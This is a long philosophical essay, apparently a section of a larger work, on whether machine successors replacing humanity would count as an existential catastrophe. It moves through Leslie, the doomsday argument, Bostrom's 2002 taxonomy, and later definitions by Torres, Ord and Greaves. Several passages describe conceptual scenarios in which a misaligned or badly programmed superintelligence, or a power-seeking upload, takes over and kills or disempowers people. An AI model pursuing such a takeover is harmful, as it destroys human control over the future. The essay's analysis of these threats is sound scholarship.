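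Leslie replied briefly, suggesting that bad philosophy might be playing a role. He thought it very uncertain whether even the smartest computers would be "truly conscious and therefore have lives worth living". A machine that feels nothing cannot be happy, however long it lasts or however cheerfully it behaves, so if the computers were not conscious, the experts would lose their reason for welcoming them.

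Leslie doubted that computers would be conscious, but he did not claim that they never could be. His article gave no reason for the doubt and did not specify a kind of consciousness, such as self-awareness or the capacity for pleasure and pain. The word "truly" suggests that he was contrasting real feeling with a convincing imitation of it, so his doubt resembles Searle's position. He was willing to assume that computers would reach any level of intelligence, so their progress since 1996 does not resolve his doubt.

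Leslie did not say that he would accept conscious machines as heirs. If they were conscious, this objection would fail, but others might remain. His "therefore" also needs more support, because a conscious being can have a miserable life. Consciousness allows a life to go well or badly for the one living it, so the experts would still have to show that the computers' lives would go well.

Leslie's review of Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* in the *London Review of Books* offers a little more evidence. Tipler expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2030 and then perhaps to colonise the universe without us. In Tipler's view they would be "our descendants, true persons". Leslie reported this without objecting, though he argued with Tipler about several other things. A reviewer does not have to dispute everything he disbelieves, so this shows at most that Leslie did not find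 the idea of a computer as a person absurd.

Leslie's later summary of his argument, *Risking human extinction* (1999), lists "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable" among the possible threats, after nanotechnology and before dangerous physics experiments. It does not make this threat depend on whether the computers are conscious. Perhaps Leslie now thought that replacement would be bad in any case, or perhaps he had no room for the qualification in a list.

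### Endings C and D, and the duty to keep humanity going

Endings C and D differ only in that the machines in D feel nothing. If only conscious beings can have lives worth living, the value of the successors' future, S, is zero in D, but in C it could be as high as the value of the lost human future. Ending D is then as bad as ending A, apart from the suffering and early death that the asteroid in A would cause.

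Leslie's disagreement with Tipler over repetition suggests why he would have cared so much about this difference. Tipler thought that a civilisation which repeated the same thoughts for ever would be pointless. Leslie answered that a repeated agony is just as awful as it was the first time, and that the same reasoning applies to pleasures. So a future could be good because of how it felt to those living in it, even if they never achieved anything new. He added that endless progress could be much better than repetition, but didn't say whether this would be because of the achievements themselves or the pleasure of making them. Either way, his argument doesn't support ending D, which has plenty of achievement but no pleasure.

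Leslie also held that we ought to keep the human race in existence, and he regarded philosophers who denied this as one of the dangers. In the 1996 article, he wrote that many of them treated ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people happen to exist. On their view, someone who will never exist cannot have a right to be born, so a generation that let humanity die out would wrong nobody. He was sure that this was bad philosophy, though he had said only that bad philosophy might be influencing the people who welcomed computers. He repeated the charge in his 1999 summary, and in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010) he again urged readers to resist philosophers who say that human extinction would be no tragedy.

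Reilly describes two of the theories that Leslie attacked. John Rawls's theory of justice as fairness requires people to treat one another fairly, but it does not imply that a large population would be better than none. Some other ethicists argue that any human population is bound to include unhappy people, so it would be better to have no population. Negative utilitarianism, which Leslie listed among the risks from philosophy, gives priority to reducing suffering and can lead to the same conclusion.

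A duty to people who may never exist needs some basis other than their rights. Leslie found one in an unusual metaphysical view. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *John Leslie*, his earlier book *Value and Existence* (1979) defended a Platonic explanation of the universe, on which it may exist because there was an ethical need for it. If the goodness of something can require it to exist, there can be a duty to bring about good lives before there is anyone to whom the duty is owed. Philosophers who think every obligation must be owed to somebody will reject this.

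Leslie spoke of a duty to keep the human race in existence, but his reason for it, the goodness of conscious lives, applies equally to conscious machines with good lives. In ending C, people would fail in the duty as he worded it, yet the machines would have the good conscious lives that were supposed to justify it. Leslie's wording also varied. In the 1996 article, he said philosophers were wrong to dismiss the extinction of "all intelligent life". Taken literally, that does not happen in C, and arguably not in D either. Since Leslie thought a machine might be very intelligent and feel nothing, "conscious life" would have expressed his concern better.

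He also did not need to prove that the machines would be unconscious to oppose replacement, because serious doubt may be enough. Suppose that the machines' future would be worth ten times as much as a human future if they were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Someone who maximised expected value would agree to replacement whenever the chance of consciousness was above one in ten. The experts could defend replacement this way, since they expected the computers to be happier and to live longer. But the calculation assumes that people must choose at once between humans and machines. They could instead build the machines without replacing humans, and wait until they understood consciousness better. Replacement would remove that option, and would leave nobody to regret the mistake if the machines were not conscious.

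### Machine consciousness today

According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review from 2025, we still do not know what consciousness is, what it does, whether it comes in degrees, which entities have it or how to test for it. There are many competing theories, and the methods for choosing among them are dubious.

The ethical half of Leslie's sentence is unsettled too. Many philosophers hold that some kind of consciousness is enough to give a being moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Others hold that consciousness is necessary for moral status, as Leslie's argument requires, and still others deny both claims. If this last group is right, the unfeeling machines in ending D might matter because of some other feature.

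Machines can now seem conscious to their users, which makes mistakes easier in both directions. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a sceptical essay, warns that people who believe their AI companions have feelings become open to exploitation, and that a society that gave such systems rights might be unable to turn them off. It also warns that treating a machine that seems conscious as though it had no feelings is psychologically unhealthy for the person doing it. A far worse mistake would be to let machines succeed humanity in the belief that this was ending C when it was ending D.

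### The doomsday argument

Leslie devoted two more chapters of his book to the doomsday argument, which he used to raise his estimate of the risk. The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered it in the early 1980s, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott later found it independently. Roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. Our place in human history is therefore fairly ordinary if humanity ends soon, but if it colonises the galaxy, we are among the earliest tiny fraction of all humans. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional when a less surprising explanation is available.

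*Apocalypse not just now*, Mark Greenberg's critique of Leslie in the London Review of Books, illustrates the reasoning with an urn. An urn holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls, and you draw number 3. That draw had a 1 in 10 chance if the urn holds 10 balls and a 1 in 100 chance if it holds 100, so it should make you more confident that the urn holds 10.

The total number of humans who will ever live takes the place of the number of balls. Suppose that before considering the argument you think there is a 1% chance that the total will be 100 billion and a 99% chance that it will be 100 trillion. You then take into account your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, which is somewhere near 60 billion. If you can treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 100 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 100 trillion on the larger.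 Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the smaller total:

(0.01 × 1/10¹¹) ÷ (0.01 × 1/10¹¹ + 0.99 × 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 0.91.

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 1% to 91%. Any rank below 100 billion gives the same result, because the increase comes entirely from the larger total being a thousand times the smaller. If the smaller total is correct, only about 40 billion people are still to be born, which would take about three centuries at roughly 130 million births a year.

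Leslie applied the argument at less than full strength. He started from a risk of 5%, which a thousandfold shift in the odds would have raised to about 98%. According to Smith, he stopped at 30% because he believed the universe might well be significantly indeterministic. If the future is still open, there may not yet be a definite total number of humans for anyone's birth rank to be evidence about. This is a reason to weaken the argument, but it does not determine by how much, so the final figure was a matter of judgement.

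Greenberg's main objection is that nobody has drawn us at random. If the balls numbered 11 to 100 are too heavy to rise from the bottom of the urn, we can't learn whether they are there by drawing ball 3. Similarly, people who have not yet been born could not be considering the argument today. Leslie answered such doubts by imagining everyone in history betting that they lived near the end. If the population grows quickly and then stops, most of them win. Greenberg replied that the proportion of winners in a whole population need not match any individual's chances.

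Reilly mentions a more familiar complaint, that an ancient Roman could have used the same argument and would have been wrong. Leslie accepted this, saying that the Roman was in an unlikely position and that good reasoning sometimes misleads people in such positions.

Another reply, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, is that we should also consider how likely we were to exist at all. On this view, we were a thousand times as likely to exist in a history with 100 trillion people as in one with 100 billion. That exactly cancels the thousandfold shift, and the probability of the smaller total returns to 1%. But the same reasoning favours any theory on which there are more observers, which is awkward because a philosopher could become almost certain that the universe is enormously populous without making any astronomical observations.

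### Whom the argument counts

So far the calculation has counted only humans. If machines succeed us, anyone using the argument has to decide whether to count them too. That means choosing what philosophers call the reference class, the group from which you regard yourself as a random draw. In his chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom derives the argument by assuming that this class includes every observer.

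The choice of reference class changes what the argument predicts. Suppose there are four possibilities. In three of them, only 100 billion humans ever live, and they are followed by nothing, by conscious machines, or by unfeeling machines. In both machine cases, there are enough machines to bring the total number of intelligent beings to 100 trillion. In the fourth, there are 100 trillion humans and no machines. The table gives each possibility's probability before and after applying the argument, for three reference classes.

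| Outcome | Before | Counting humans only | Counting conscious beings | Counting all intelligent beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows, as in ending A | 1% | 32% | 48% | 91% |
| Conscious machines follow, as in C | 1% | 32% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Unfeeling machines follow, as in D | 1% | 32% | 48% | 0.09% |
| Long human future | 97% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

With only humans in the class, the argument cannot distinguish extinction from replacement. It makes an early end to human births much more probable, but the first three outcomes, which were equally likely beforehand, remain equally likely. Someone who accepted this version and agreed with Moravec could accept its conclusion calmly, since it would be compatible with a flourishing civilisation of our machine descendants.

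If the class includes all intelligent beings, that reassurance no longer holds. If there were going to be trillions of machines, you would probably have been one of them, so the fact that you are human is strong evidence against any future with a large machine population. An empty planet becomes by far the most likely outcome. Ending E would not become less likely in this way if a single machine did all the killing and made no others, because it would add only one member to the class.

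The column for conscious beings should worry anyone who shares Leslie's values. Counting only conscious beings is also arguably the most natural choice, because it makes little sense to say you might have been something without experiences. The argument then counts against conscious successors but not unfeeling ones, so ending C becomes very improbable, while D becomes as likely as extinction with no successors. People who found the argument convincing and expected machines to take over in large numbers would have reason to expect those machines to feel nothing.

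Leslie usually stated the argument in terms of humans, and other people soon noticed the ambiguity. When Reilly explained the long future that the argument makes improbable, he described the species "or conscious entities of its devising" colonising space, as though it made no difference which. In August 1998, the economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom debated the point on an internet mailing list. Bostrom's *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998) quotes Hanson's suggestion that the argument points to "change" and not necessarily to "doom". There might be no more creatures like us because our descendants had changed, without anything having destroyed them. Bostrom suspected this was a viable alternative but thought it depended on the correct choice of reference class.

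Nobody in the debate had a rule for making that choice. Hanson warned against defining "like us" as anything at least as intelligent as we are, because people at any point in history could draw the line just below themselves. He thought it better to exclude much smarter creatures as well. Leslie had considered a complaint about whether to leave out early humans, but as far as Bostrom knew, he had never considered excluding machine minds for being too different. Bostrom called it a deep problem. He thought there might be a loophole if such minds differed fundamentally from biological ones, but he was not yet certain.

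Uploads are harder to exclude than machines built from scratch. Another participant proposed that most future minds might be copies of people already alive, in which case we could be only halfway through the organic human race. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, replied by asking why being organic was relevant. He also pointed out that one can count moments of experience instead of people, so a few very long lives count as much as many short ones. Someone who was uploaded and lived for a million years would spend nearly all of that time as an upload. Anyone hoping to reach ending B in person would then have to explain why they find themselves in the first few decades, still in a biological body.

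## Bostrom's 2002 definition and where it puts machine successors

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published *Existential Risks* in March 2002, when Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale. He knew the earlier dispute among Leslie, Joy and Moravec well. They had argued about whether anything would be lost if machines took over from people. In the paper, Bostrom calls Leslie's book excellent, thanks Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions, and cites Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* on superintelligence. He also tries to define what could be lost.

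### Intelligent life or humankind

Bostrom began by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that the victim can endure, while genocide is a local risk that is terminal for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal. He defined it as the risk of something that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

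Bostrom's definition covers outcomes in which intelligent life that came from Earth is either annihilated or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. He did not count a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

In the next sentence he wrote that an existential risk is one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled". For an asteroid or a nuclear war, this more or less restates the definition, because for now humans are the only intelligent life on Earth that anyone has in mind. Once there are intelligent machines, humankind and Earth-originating intelligent life are different things. In ending C, where humanity dwindles and conscious machines carry on, humankind disappears but Earth-originating intelligent life flourishes. A later disaster could also destroy the machines, and Earth-originating intelligent life with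 them, long after the last human had died.

Bostrom used both standards throughout the paper. In the abstract, he put "our extinction" alongside the loss of what intelligent life from Earth might have achieved. He later explained that a "global" risk affects the whole of humankind "(and our successors)". The parenthesis extends the group beyond *Homo sapiens*, but he did not say who qualifies as a successor.

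### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity.

- Bang: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- Crunch: human life goes on in some form, but humankind can never develop into posthumanity.
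- Shriek: some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- Whimper: a posthuman civilisation arises, then slowly and irreversibly evolves until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of highly enhanced beings, with much greater abilities and much longer lives, "that we might one day be able to become". The word "we" suggests that present-day people, or at least their descendants, would become the posthumans. The definition does not obviously cover machines designed from scratch.

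The crunches show how little weight Bostrom gave to the survival of the species by itself. One of them is technological arrest, in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult and never happens. He would have counted this as an existential disaster even if people lived in peace and good health for as long as the planet lasted. Under his scheme, however, the species could disappear as part of a success. Salon (2023) published an example in which genetic engineering produces a new species of ageless posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out.

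The five endings fall into his classes as follows.

| Ending | Humankind | Earth-originating intelligent life | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asteroid | Ends | Ends | Bang |
| B: uploads | Continues, if uploads are still people | Continues | None, unless the uploads' future is very narrow |
| C: conscious machines | Ends | Continues | No class clearly fits |
| D: unfeeling machines | Ends | Continues, if unfeeling machines count as life | Shriek or whimper, if what we value requires consciousness |
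| E: arbitrary goal | Ends | Continues, if the machine counts as life | Bostrom's list supports both bang and shriek |

Uploads are the clearest case of posthumans that "we" might become, so ending B comes closest to what Bostrom hoped for. But uploading can also lead to the first of his shrieks, in which one upload improves its own intelligence, uses that gain to find further improvements, and leaves everybody else far behind. It can then stop other people from uploading. The posthuman world may come to reflect the preferences of this one egoistical upload, and in the worst case would be "worse than worthless".

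Ending C is harder to place. A bang requires intelligent life to end and a crunch requires human life to continue, so C is neither. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity, but in C humans build machines and die out without becoming posthuman themselves. If "we" is read strictly, C therefore fits no class. If the machines count as posthuman, C could be a shriek, depending on whether their future is a narrow band of what is desirable. That is uncertain because they share many human values but not all of them. Bostrom acknowledged that unless we know what is desirable, "we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks".

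Even the class of bangs depends on the value judgement that being alive is not worse than not existing. Bostrom briefly considered whether humanity might decide to stop reproducing, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes. He thought this unlikely, and added that if it really were better not to exist, we should not call the result an existential disaster.

He also asked whether a desirable future has to include the people alive now, many of whom would very much like to become posthuman. If it does, a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would still be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then. The world's 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year, would already be part of a potentially existential disaster. Ending B could meet this requirement if it came soon enough, but Ending C, in which humanity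 dwindles over generations, could not. Neither could an ordinary human future without longer lives. Bostrom called the underlying problem profound and left it open.

### The machine that appears twice

Bostrom introduced his eleven bangs as ways in which Earth-originating intelligent life might go extinct, and ranked them roughly by how probable he thought each was. The fourth is a badly programmed superintelligence, the machine described earlier that converts the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematics problem. But this machine also comes from Earth and is more intelligent than the people it kills, so if it counts as life, Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct.

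Bostrom lists a flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks, in a single sentence. "Again", he writes, there is the possibility that a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the faulty goals people have mistakenly given it. Listing it twice could be an inconsistency, or he could have had two scenarios in mind.

Bostrom was not using "life" in a biological sense, so the inconsistency can't be removed just by pointing out that a calculator the size of the solar system does not eat, grow or have offspring. His third bang is that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. In that case we are already minds running on a computer, and he still treated the shutdown as the extinction of intelligent life. A mind therefore does not need a biological body to count as intelligent life in his sense, though this leaves open whether a machine quite unlike a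 human mind would count.

The more natural explanation is that Bostrom meant two different outcomes of the same programming mistake. The superintelligence in the bang would "annihilate humankind", while the one in the shriek "takes over". A machine could take over and keep people alive in a world arranged around some trivial purpose. In the next shriek on his list, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and imposes a repressive regime that realises only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. People would presumably also be alive under that regime.

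On this interpretation, the two entries differ in whether people survive. That makes sense of both, but only by treating a bang as the death of humankind, and Bostrom had defined it as the death of intelligent life. It also fits badly with a note he attached to the catch-all entry for shrieks. There he dismissed as extremely improbable the idea, common in the media, that robots about as capable as humans would exterminate us in a conventional war. If the death of all humans were enough for a bang, such a war would belong with the bangs. The note is only weak evidence against the interpretation, though, because he may have put it near the other takeovers without much thought.

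In another note, Bostrom imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and discusses whether this could be a whimper. He probably meant a crunch, because the note belongs to the list of crunches and the scenario matches his definition of one. Either way, he says the machine would have to be too limited to "itself count as some form of posthumanity". Otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. So a superintelligence could count as posthuman even though nobody had become it, which contradicts his account of posthumans as beings that "we" might become.

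The note also suggests a third explanation of the double entry. Perhaps the calculating machine is among the bangs because it is too limited to count as posthumanity, while the superintelligence among the shrieks has enough to count as an inferior version of it. The calculating machine's limitation cannot be intelligence, since Bostrom assumes that its enormous intellectual advantage lets it kill everyone. It would have to lack something else, such as consciousness or any interest beyond its calculation. Bostrom did not say this, but if he meant it, whether intelligent life has gone extinct depends on what the survivor is like.

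The paper's wording is inconsistent, because Bostrom defined bangs by the loss of intelligent life but relied on the loss of humankind when he described the calculating machine. This doesn't change his verdict on ending E, since bangs and shrieks are both existential disasters, but it matters a great deal for ending C. If the death of humankind is enough, C is a disaster however well the machines live. If the test is the loss of intelligent life, C can be a disaster only through a loss of potential, and someone has to judge how good the machines' future would be.

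### Why the successor's values decide

Bostrom counted the rule of an upload that seizes power as a disaster because he objected to the upload's preferences. Descent and consciousness, the tests used by Moravec and Leslie, do not explain his verdicts. The upload has human memories and a human past, and it is conscious, assuming the transfer succeeded. Under Moravec's pattern identity, it would be the same person as before.

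Bostrom cannot have meant capability by "potential" either. If he had meant the power to think, build and spread through space, his verdicts would make no sense, because the calculating machine would have fulfilled that potential better than humanity ever did. He must have meant a potential for something good.

The judgement also depends on whose standards are used. Bostrom explained that the victims of a "terminal" risk would either die or lose much of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". A human ruled by a selfish upload has lost this, but the upload and the calculating machine each have exactly the life they wanted. If the machine is part of the intelligent life at stake, its satisfaction would seem to count in favour of the outcome. Bostrom avoided this result in his account of whimpers by writing that "the things we value" would disappear. He was judging successors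 by our standards, or at least by standards he expected his readers to share.

For Bostrom, the replacement of people by machines was not necessarily a catastrophe, but it could be one even if the machines were brilliant and descended from us. He judged the outcome by how much of value the successors would bring about. A superintelligence strong enough to take over would shape the whole future according to its goals, so the answer depended mainly on those goals. He referred readers to *Friendly AI*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which dealt with how to give a machine benevolent goals. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help reduce other dangers, such as the misuse of nanotechnology, and because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

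Descent still played some role in Bostrom's classification. He counted the gradual conquest of our descendants by an extraterrestrial civilisation as one of his whimpers, and did not ask whether the conquerors might have admirable values. Successors from Earth could be welcome if their values were good, but the phrase "Earth-originating" in his definition excludes successors from elsewhere, whatever they are like.

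The definition also had practical consequences, because Bostrom based a rule of thumb on it. The rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy gives an 80% chance of a good human or posthuman future, another gives an 85% chance of ending C, and the alternative in both cases is disaster. Maxipok favours the second policy if C is okay, even though it leads to a world without people, but favours the first if C is a disaster, because the second then has no chance of an okay outcome. Bostrom said that the rule was not absolute and that there were other moral aims, so he could have rejected the second policy on other grounds. But anyone who follows the rule needs to know whether C counts as an existential disaster.

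### Torres's objections

Torres's cases of good and bad extinction were part of a broader criticism of Bostrom's wording. Torres noticed in 2015 that Bostrom's paper contained two definitions, and that other people often used the one about humankind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for example, said on its website that an existential risk threatens "the existence of our entire species". Anyone can in principle check whether a species has died out, but Torres called the definition about intelligent life and its potential "thoroughly normative", because nobody can apply it without deciding what is valuable.

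Both main terms in Bostrom's definition, "intelligent life" and "potential", are hard to apply. If humans died in a long volcanic winter and chimpanzees survived, intelligent life might not have been annihilated, since chimpanzees are surely intelligent to some degree. One could reply that a planet of chimpanzees has lost most of its potential, but people disagree about what potential means. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to go beyond their present limits, may think it lies in becoming posthuman. An anarcho-primitivist may think life would reach its full potential if people went back to hunting and gathering. Torres argued that no fact could settle such a dispute.

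This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's crunches, since a primitivist might consider permanent technological arrest close to ideal. The criticism is weaker against his treatment of ending E, because people with very different ideals can agree that some successors would be terrible. A transhumanist and a primitivist would both be appalled by a solar system that did nothing but arithmetic.

The example of bad extinction is weaker than Torres suggested. The triumph of the religious extremist's copies closely resembles Bostrom's first shriek, the takeover by a single upload, and Bostrom could have said that the extremists' future was an extremely narrow band of what is desirable. In a note, Torres acknowledged that the example relied on transhumanism's idea of potential, which emphasises growth and technical progress, and the extremists have plenty of both. The example therefore works only against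 readers who measure potential by achievement rather than by value.

Torres also criticised a chart that Bostrom published in 2008. In the 2002 paper, the scope of a risk could be personal, local or global, and the 2008 chart added "transgenerational". Torres pointed out that the first three describe how widely a harm spreads at one time, while "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts, so the chart should treat them separately. Ageing kills every individual everywhere, but new people are born and the population continues. An existential risk would have to affect everyone, terminally, in every later generation.

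This answers Bostrom's worry about people now alive, at least if what matters is the population and not its current members. But in the case of replacement, the answer depends on who belongs to the population. If Moravec's robots do, the end of the last human generation resembles ageing, with some members dying and others taking over; otherwise it is an extinction.

### "Desirable future development"

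Bostrom had changed the definition by the time Torres wrote. In *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?* (2009), he kept almost the old wording, referring to risks that would permanently and drastically curtail the "future potential" of intelligent life. But in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction", or with a drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development".

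The word "premature" allows for the fact that nothing can live for ever. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that humanity will eventually end even if it survives for as long as physics permits, and that such an end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that running out of usable energy after an astronomically long time might be the best we could hope for, but his definition didn't mention it.

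The addition of "desirable" matters more for replacement. In 2002 the word appeared in the description of a shriek, and now it was part of the definition of existential risk. A reader could no longer suppose that the extremist uploads, or the calculating machine, had fulfilled the potential of intelligent life merely by growing powerful. Bostrom's new wording deals with Torres's example of bad extinction more directly than the old wording did, if we are justified in calling the extremists' future undesirable, but it doesn't settle disagreements about what is desirable.

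Bostrom also explained in 2013 why he did not define humanity as a biological species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes the passage. He saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If people evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with us, he wrote, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense. Finneron-Burns says more generally that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans.

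In both of Bostrom's examples, evolution and self-modification, humans change gradually. These examples support ending B and Torres's case of good extinction. Ending C goes further, because the humans in it do not change into anything. Bostrom's argument about species applies to C only if what we have reason to value can exist in a being that was never human.

### Ord's reading of "humanity"

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves explains that Ord thought it unnecessary to mention extinction separately, since humanity loses its potential if it dies out. Someone who read only this definition might think that Ord had gone back to protecting the human species.

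In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord wrote that he did not think only humans count. He focused on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and moral argument, and can therefore examine the world and choose to do what is best. If we ever create "new kinds of moral agents", he wanted readers to include them in the word "humanity". Under that definition, a machine could be part of humanity without a human body or past.

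Ord's explanation gives a clearer answer about ending E than Bostrom's 2002 paper does, because it doesn't require deciding whether a machine that cares only about an arbitrary goal is intelligent life. Such a machine might understand moral arguments without being moved by them. It would not be a moral agent in Ord's sense, so humanity would have ended when the last person died. In ending C, the machines share many human values and can presumably revise them in response to argument, so they would be part of humanity, and its potential might survive with them.

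Ending D is more difficult because its unfeeling machines behave exactly like those in C, weighing moral reasons, apologising for their mistakes and changing their minds. Humanity survives in D if this behaviour is enough to make them moral agents, but not if responding to a reason requires some inner experience of its force. Even if the machines are moral agents, they might achieve little of value, because nobody in their world enjoys anything.

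Torres's extremist uploads are former humans with deeply mistaken moral beliefs, but people with mistaken beliefs are still moral agents. The uploads might therefore belong to humanity on Ord's reading, even after they had killed the rest of it. The catastrophe would then be the loss of humanity's potential, and whether that potential was lost would depend on how likely the extremists were to change their minds one day.

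Convergence Analysis points out another difference between the two definitions. If humans died out, a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth millions of years later, and it would literally be Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom had written elsewhere that such a species would not be part of the future of humanity. Convergence Analysis therefore preferred to speak of humanity "or its 'descendants'". This keeps Moravec's idea that successors should come from us, but also requires them to have the potential to bring about morally valuable outcomes.

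Convergence Analysis considered defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value anywhere in the universe, without mentioning descent. It rejected this definition partly because valuable life might exist on other planets and might continue whatever happened here. But its preferred definition also has an odd consequence, because it would count the loss of humanity and all its descendants as an existential catastrophe even if other moral agents were ready to use our part of the universe well, in which case the loss might not be very bad.

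### Sentience and expected value

Greaves considered what kind of life a definition based on extinction should cover. She argued that humans are special among the species now on Earth because they have both high intelligence and an unusually high capacity for well-being. If intelligent machines had both properties, their replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves therefore added "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase and suggested counting the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

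With this addition, D counts as an extinction and C does not. It would also explain why the calculating machine of 2002 could belong among the bangs, if the machine feels nothing. But Greaves noted that a takeover by unfeeling AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. If the unfeeling machines in D bred happy animals on thousands of planets, their world might contain more happiness than any human future. What matters in this version is the machines' goals, even for someone who agrees with Leslie that only conscious lives are worth living.

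Greaves also asked what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing would destroy it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. A totalitarian regime with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow would not rule out the best future, but it should still count as a catastrophe. The same applies to a machine with a 1% chance of one day adopting better goals. Torres had made a related complaint about the word "permanent", which excludes a collapse lasting billions of years if civilisation eventually recovers.

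Greaves preferred to interpret potential as expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. One version of the resulting test can be written as

V₁ − V₂ > α(V₁ − V₀).

Here V₁ is the expected value before the event, V₂ is the expected value after it, and V₀ is the expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value of humanity's future, where α is large but below 1.

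Suppose that V₁ is 100 and V₀ is zero, and that people hand over control to machines that might turn out like those in C, with a future worth 80, or like the one in E, with a future worth nothing. If the chance of C is q, the expected value after the handover is 80q. The handover is then an existential catastrophe if q is below 12.5% with α at 0.9, or below 62.5% with α at 0.5. Whether it counts as one therefore depends on how confident people are about the machines' values and on how large a loss they require.

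### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, adopts Bostrom's 2013 wording and notes that the category also covers collapses from which humanity never recovers. It then concentrates on scenarios that could lead to extinction and, for its purposes, allows the terms to be used interchangeably. This is convenient for asteroids or pandemics, but where machines might succeed humanity, it blurs the same distinction that Bostrom's two sentences blurred in 2002.

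Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the possible outcomes more carefully into three: the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but can never regain meaningful influence over the future. Any one of these counts as existential. No biological human remains in any of the five endings, so all five would qualify, including the uploads in B and even Torres's kinder species.

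Sienicki and Sienicki anticipate this objection. They write that the disappearance of a species and the destruction of humanity's potential are "different claims", and that they treat extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. This approach is reasonable in a study of hazardous AI, where most of the scenarios resemble E, but it leaves open which successors would preserve humanity's prospects.

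*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might conserve *Homo sapiens* as people conserve giant pandas and still create a future of almost no value. And if AI killed everyone, "human-originating civilization" would not have gone extinct, because the machines would carry it on. The essay concludes that someone who cared only about the survival of such a civilisation would have no reason to work on aligning AI with human values. On this account, Bostrom's calculating machine of 2002 would be a disaster even if it annihilated no one, because of what it does with the future.

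The essay's main target is Maxipok, which divides outcomes into disasters and okay ones. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without that government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, its expected value is 99, compared with 95 under the government. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the risk of disaster counts.

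The same problem arises with successors. Two designs for the machines of ending C might both avoid an existential catastrophe, but one might preserve 60% of what we value and the other 90%. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer either. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports Bostrom's defence that the concept works best when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that civilisations which are good enough may improve until they are close to the best possible. If so, the machines that began at 60% would eventually catch up. The essay replies that a ruler with secure power might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. A machine with fixed goals could do the same. The essay therefore proposes a wider category, "grand challenges", for events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least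 0.1%. The choice between the two designs would easily qualify.

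## Bostrom's scenario of successors who survive without anything of value

The machines of ending C share many human values when they take over, but their descendants might not. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom described how a civilisation of intelligent machines could flourish, fight no wars and still lose everything we care about. He called this an evolutionary whimper, because "whimpers" was his name for disasters in which a posthuman civilisation gradually goes wrong. His longer account, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), had circulated as a draft since May 2001.

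Bostrom described this outcome, without predicting it, to weaken confidence in what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has brought progress so far and will continue to do so. Evolution has led from simple organisms to beings with language and science. But even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would be living on the remaining planets and would see the same record of success.

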